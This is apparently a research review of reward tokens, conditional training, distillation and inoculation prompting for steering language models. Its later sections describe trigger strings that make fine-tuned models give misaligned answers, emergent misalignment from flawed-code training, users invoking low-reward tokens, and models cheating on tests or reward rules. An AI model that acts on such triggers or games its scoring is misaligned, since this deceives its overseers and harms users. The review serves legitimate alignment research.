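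## Does the token still steer the model when the context changes?

A well-chosen reward target is useful only if the token still affects what the model writes. In training, the token appears in a familiar place and usually matches the text around it. In deployment, it may be missing, thousands of words back, or inconsistent with the prompt. The developers may also have trained the model further since it learned the token.

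Bayes' rule also limits how much more likely a label can make a continuation partway through an answer. The limit depends on how often answers with the same opening earn the label. If 99% of them do, the label can make a continuation at most about 1% more likely, although it can still rule out a rare continuation that would keep the answer from earning the label. If only 1% do, the label can make a continuation up to 100 times as likely. An ideal token can therefore raise the probability of a continuation far more when the text so far contradicts the label than when it already fits.

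A real network also has the fewest examples to learn from when the prompt contradicts the token, because text that begins badly seldom gets a high label. In the earlier results, the good token from conditional pretraining kept most of its effect on toxicity after hostile openings, but Quark's top token for positive text produced positive text less than half the time after negative prompts.

A user may also explicitly ask for something the token is meant to prevent, such as an insulting poem under a "not toxic" token. An ideal model would give one of the few responses that would still be labeled "not toxic", perhaps a mild poem or a refusal. But a model that learned the token from web pages or story openings may have seen no such requests in that data.

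### Missing and distant tokens

A token can go missing by accident. Another company may build on the model without knowing about the token, or a program may cut the oldest part of a long conversation to fit the model's input limit. If the model saw both labelled and unlabelled text in training, its answers without a token should be the usual mixture of good and bad. If every training example had a token, a prompt without one is unlike anything the model was trained on, and the training objective doesn't determine what the model will write. Quark's penalty for drifting from the original model applies only to predictions made with a token, so it doesn't cover this case.

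The conditional pretraining in Korbak's thesis left 1% of sentences unlabelled, so the model had some practice without labels. The training objective also counts the labels as part of the text to predict:

$$\log \pi_\theta(c^1,x^1,c^2,x^2,\dots)$$

Here each $x^i$ is a sentence or a line of code, and $c^i$ is its "good" or "bad" token. The model therefore learns to write labels as well as sentences. If a user supplies only the first good token, the model can produce a bad one before a later sentence, unless the program blocks it. If that happened before 2% of sentences, about a third of 20-sentence answers would contain at least one sentence labelled bad. Korbak scored samples of at most 128 tokens, which is only a few sentences, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the first label steers a long answer.

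A reward token could lose influence as the text grows longer because of how transformers, the networks behind most language models, use earlier text. At each step, the network scores every earlier token for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If a reward token gets 100 times the weight of an ordinary token, it has half of the total weight among 100 ordinary tokens, but only about 1% among 10,000. The network can learn to compensate by copying information about the reward token to later positions, but training only on short texts doesn't require this.

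Korbak found that labelling each sentence works substantially better than labelling whole documents, which is consistent with a token's influence weakening with distance. However, a sentence's own label also describes it more accurately than a document's label does, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of distance. A direct test would keep the token and the request the same and vary only the amount of neutral text between them.

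### Reward tokens in tool use

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used reward tokens in longer interactions, where a model completes a task by calling a series of programs. The tasks came from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that simulates systems such as a file system and a support desk. An attempt succeeds only if it leaves the system in the right state and makes every required call with the right parameters.

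RC-GRPO is meant to fix a weakness in GRPO. If all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, none differs from the group's average, and the model learns nothing from them. With five attempts per group, a model that succeeds 95% of the time produces such a group in about 77% of cases. RC-GRPO uses reward tokens to make the attempts differ.

1. The researchers fine-tune the model on 720 successful attempts with a high-reward token and 720 failed ones with a low-reward token. The successes are the benchmark's own solutions. The failures come from Qwen2.5-7B and include mistakes such as copying a file instead of moving it.
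2. During reinforcement learning, the program picks the high or low token at random for each of the five attempts in a group. If the model succeeds 95% of the time with the high token and 5% of the time with the low one, only about 6% of groups have identical results.

At test time, the model gets the high token. The test set has 80 tasks, so each task is worth 1.25 percentage points.

| Tokens learned beforehand | Tokens during reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
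|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 48.75% (39 tasks) | 35.00% (28 tasks) |
| No | Yes | 46.25% (37 tasks) | 35.00% (28 tasks) |
| Yes | No | 73.75% (59 tasks) | 46.25% (37 tasks) |
| Yes | Yes | 85.00% (68 tasks) | 48.75% (39 tasks) |

Introducing the tokens only during reinforcement learning didn't help. This makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned what the two tokens mean should make the same kind of attempt with either one.

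Learning the tokens beforehand brought most of the improvement, but other differences in training may explain part of it. Fine-tuning with tokens used twice as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning and made five passes through them instead of two, for five times as many updates. Zhong and colleagues also list different batch sizes for reinforcement learning, 256 with tokens and 64 without. With tokens in both stages, Qwen solved nine more tasks but LLaMA solved only two more, and the results have no error bars.

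The researchers argue that the tokens helped by keeping the attempts in each group different, not by making the model more random. The model's entropy, a measure of randomness, fell by about half during training while its reward rose. They also report that the gap between the best and worst normalised rewards in a group averaged 3.58 late in training when both stages used tokens, and 3.46 when reinforcement learning did not. These figures are hard to interpret because, by the researchers' formula, five all-or-nothing rewards can't produce a gap above 2.5, so the logged figure must measure something slightly different.

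The test tasks come from the same benchmark and the same four categories as the training tasks, so this is not a test under prompt shift. Some test tasks may even be variants of training tasks. Zhong and colleagues split the tasks by question number to keep variants together. But if each of the benchmark's 200 questions had one variant in every category, that split would have put 20 tasks from each category in the test set, and the actual numbers are 17, 18, 22 and 23.

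The study also doesn't report accuracy with the low token or with no token at test time, so the 85% measures how well the trained model works but not how much of its success depends on the token. Without those comparisons, there is also a limit to what we can learn about whether the token still steers the model from far back in the context. On tasks with long contexts, Qwen solved 21 of 23 with tokens in both stages and 19 of 23 with tokens learned only beforehand. It's also unclear how far back the token was, because the method description puts it before every turn the model takes, while the sample training data has it once, at the end of the user's first message.

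### Training after the token is learned

Later training can change what a token means, as in RC-GRPO's second stage. An attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, whichever token it had, so reinforcement learning also pushes the model to succeed under the low token. A KL penalty slows this change by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour under each token. For example, success might rise from 80% to 95% with the high token and from 20% to 70% with the low one. The high token would still lead to success more often, but the low token would no longer stand for failure.

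This would also weaken the method itself. Zhong and colleagues prove that the variance of rewards within a group is, on average, at least

$$\frac{G-1}{G}\,p(1-p)\,\epsilon^2$$

where *G* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance of picking the high token, and ε is the gap between the two tokens' success rates. With five attempts and equal chances, a gap of 0.6 guarantees a variance of 0.072, but a gap of 0.25 guarantees only 0.0125. The proof concerns the model at the start of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't rule out such a decline. To preserve the tokens' levels, the reward would have to depend on whether each result matched the request.

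Later training without tokens can also erase a token's effect, because it changes the weights that the effect depends on and the new data does nothing to restore it. If the new examples are all good, the model may start to write good answers under every token. If they include bad text, the model's ordinary behaviour gets worse, and the high token has to change that behaviour more to produce good answers. When Maini and colleagues taught their safety tag, described earlier, only during fine-tuning, it lost its association after further training on harmless data.

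Korbak compares alignment to a layer cake, in which each training stage builds on the previous stage's model and adds evidence about what people want. A reward token can stay in use throughout if developers label the data at every stage. Korbak notes that labelling takes little compute compared with pretraining, since the scorer can be much smaller than the language model. When he instead added the two labels to a finished model's vocabulary, performance dropped temporarily.

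### Moving the behaviour into the default

Developers can avoid depending on a reward token by using distillation to train the model to behave well without one. The model writes answers with extra context in its input, and developers then train it to give the same answers without that context. If the context were a high-reward token, the model would learn to answer by default as it does with the token. Its behaviour on new prompts would then not depend on how it handles the token, but the default behaviour would still have to generalise from the training prompts.

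*Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) tests this with instructions instead of reward tokens. Each of its five instructions suggests a strategy for maths problems, such as looking for symmetry. The model attempts every training problem once with each instruction and three times with none. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and a distillation term uses the successful attempts that had an instruction to train the model to solve problems when it is given none.

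They then tested the model without instructions on five sets of maths problems, some from competitions. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| Model size and answer limit | Baseline | With instructions and distillation | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 24.4% | 25.6% | +5.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 28.7% | 29.7% | +3.5% |
| 4 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 36.1% | 34.5% | −4.5% |

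The first row averages five training runs and the others average three. Only the gain in the first row is reliably above zero. Without the distillation term, the smaller model reached 24.8% in the first setting, so distillation added 0.8 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that just includes zero. This is weak evidence that a model needs explicit distillation to carry behaviour over to prompts without instructions.

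Which attempts were distilled mattered more. In a single run, distilling every instructed attempt, right or wrong, left the model 12.9% below the baseline in relative terms. A reward token also elicits some answers that don't match their reward label, so developers who distil its behaviour should probably rescore the answers first.

Dilkes and colleagues traced the different results for the two model sizes to how the instructions affected the models before training. They gave the untrained models 256 attempts at each problem. The smaller model solved 54.4% of problems at least once with instructions and 51.2% without. The larger model solved 55.8% with instructions and 63.3% without, so there was little extra ability to transfer. After training, the smaller model still solved more problems in 256 attempts with the instructions (50.8%) than without them (47.5%), which suggests that some of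 the ability they brought out had not become part of its default behavior.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, used the opening of an answer as the extra context. They made a step-by-step reasoning model begin its response with a few tokens from another model's direct answer. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 18.9% to 20.7%, and its median response length fell by more than half. They then used such openings to guide some attempts during reinforcement learning. After this training, the model reached 28.3% without an opening.

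Its score on a maths competition rose slightly, from 80.5% to 81.5%. The model had learned to begin factual questions with a direct answer while keeping its usual approach to difficult maths. The prompt itself now served the purpose of the extra context. This is convenient when the kind of prompt is clear, but an unfamiliar prompt may bring out the wrong behaviour, and the user then has no token to correct it.

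### Keeping low-reward behaviour under its token

Developers who keep bad answers in the training set rely on the model behaving badly only when the prompt contains the low-reward token. If users can put that token in their own prompts, they can request the bad behaviour directly.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied a closely related form of containment. They add an instruction asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then remove it at test time. In one experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered general chat prompts in English, often still in capitals. Its use of Spanish remained tied to the instruction even on this new kind of prompt.

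Their explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model as a whole to change. In next-token training, the push to raise the correct next token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If an instruction raises *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

On this account, a new reward token should do little to contain bad behaviour at first, because it doesn't yet make that behaviour more likely. Tan and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on code with hidden security flaws. This training makes a model more likely to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced the effect, but adding a meaningless trigger string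 in the same place did not.

However, every example in that experiment had flawed code and the same string, so nothing in the data tied the flaws to the string. Another experiment included the contrast that reward tokens provide, training the model on 6,000 examples of flawed code with a trigger string in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. The model then gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned answers when it was absent. This is encouraging for containment, but it is also direct evidence that a token learned on one kind of prompt can steer answers to another, since the model learned the trigger from coding tasks and the test measured misalignment more broadly.

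The trigger's effect also depended on the text that accompanied it in training. In another version, every training example had a system prompt (a background instruction from the developer) saying that the assistant was malicious only when an unusual token appeared. The trigger then lost most of its effect when the model was tested with a neutral system prompt. It lost much less when the training prompt called the assistant evil without mentioning a token. A reward token might fail in the same way if developers explained it in a system prompt during training and then omitted the explanation in deployment.

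Teaching a label's meaning in advance worked unevenly. Tan and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish text in capitals, with one of the two names in front. "Bob" kept Spanish out of the model's default responses about as well as a plain instruction did, but "Alice" kept capitals out less effectively. The model had learned what both names meant, so a developer can't assume that a reward token will keep bad behaviour out of the default responses just because it reliably produces that behaviour on request.

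Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) reports that the technique reduced toxicity, flattery of the user and cheating on tests or scoring rules. Instructions that brought out the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training tended to limit it better after training. This suggests that a low label written as a plain description, such as "a rude answer", might work better than a new symbol, at least early in training.

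In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the "malicious, evil" training instruction did not fully confine the bad behaviour to prompts that included it. Without the instruction, the models still wrote flawed code and on rare occasions gave misaligned answers, so it had contained most of the broader malice but not the habit of writing flawed code. A short system prompt about the security of the model's code could also bring out broad misalignment, although that prompt had not appeared in training and didn't ask for malice. An unfamiliar prompt that resembles the setting of the low-reward examples might therefore bring out the behaviour in those examples, even without the low token.

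These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues mention related work by Azarbal and colleagues, who found that a similar method can reduce cheating in reinforcement learning. In a separate case study, Azarbal and colleagues found that removing the context that explained a behaviour increased cheating. Distillation removes the context on purpose, so it may also increase cheating. Keeping only the answers that score well doesn't fully solve the problem, because an answer can earn a high score by a method that developers would not want as the default.
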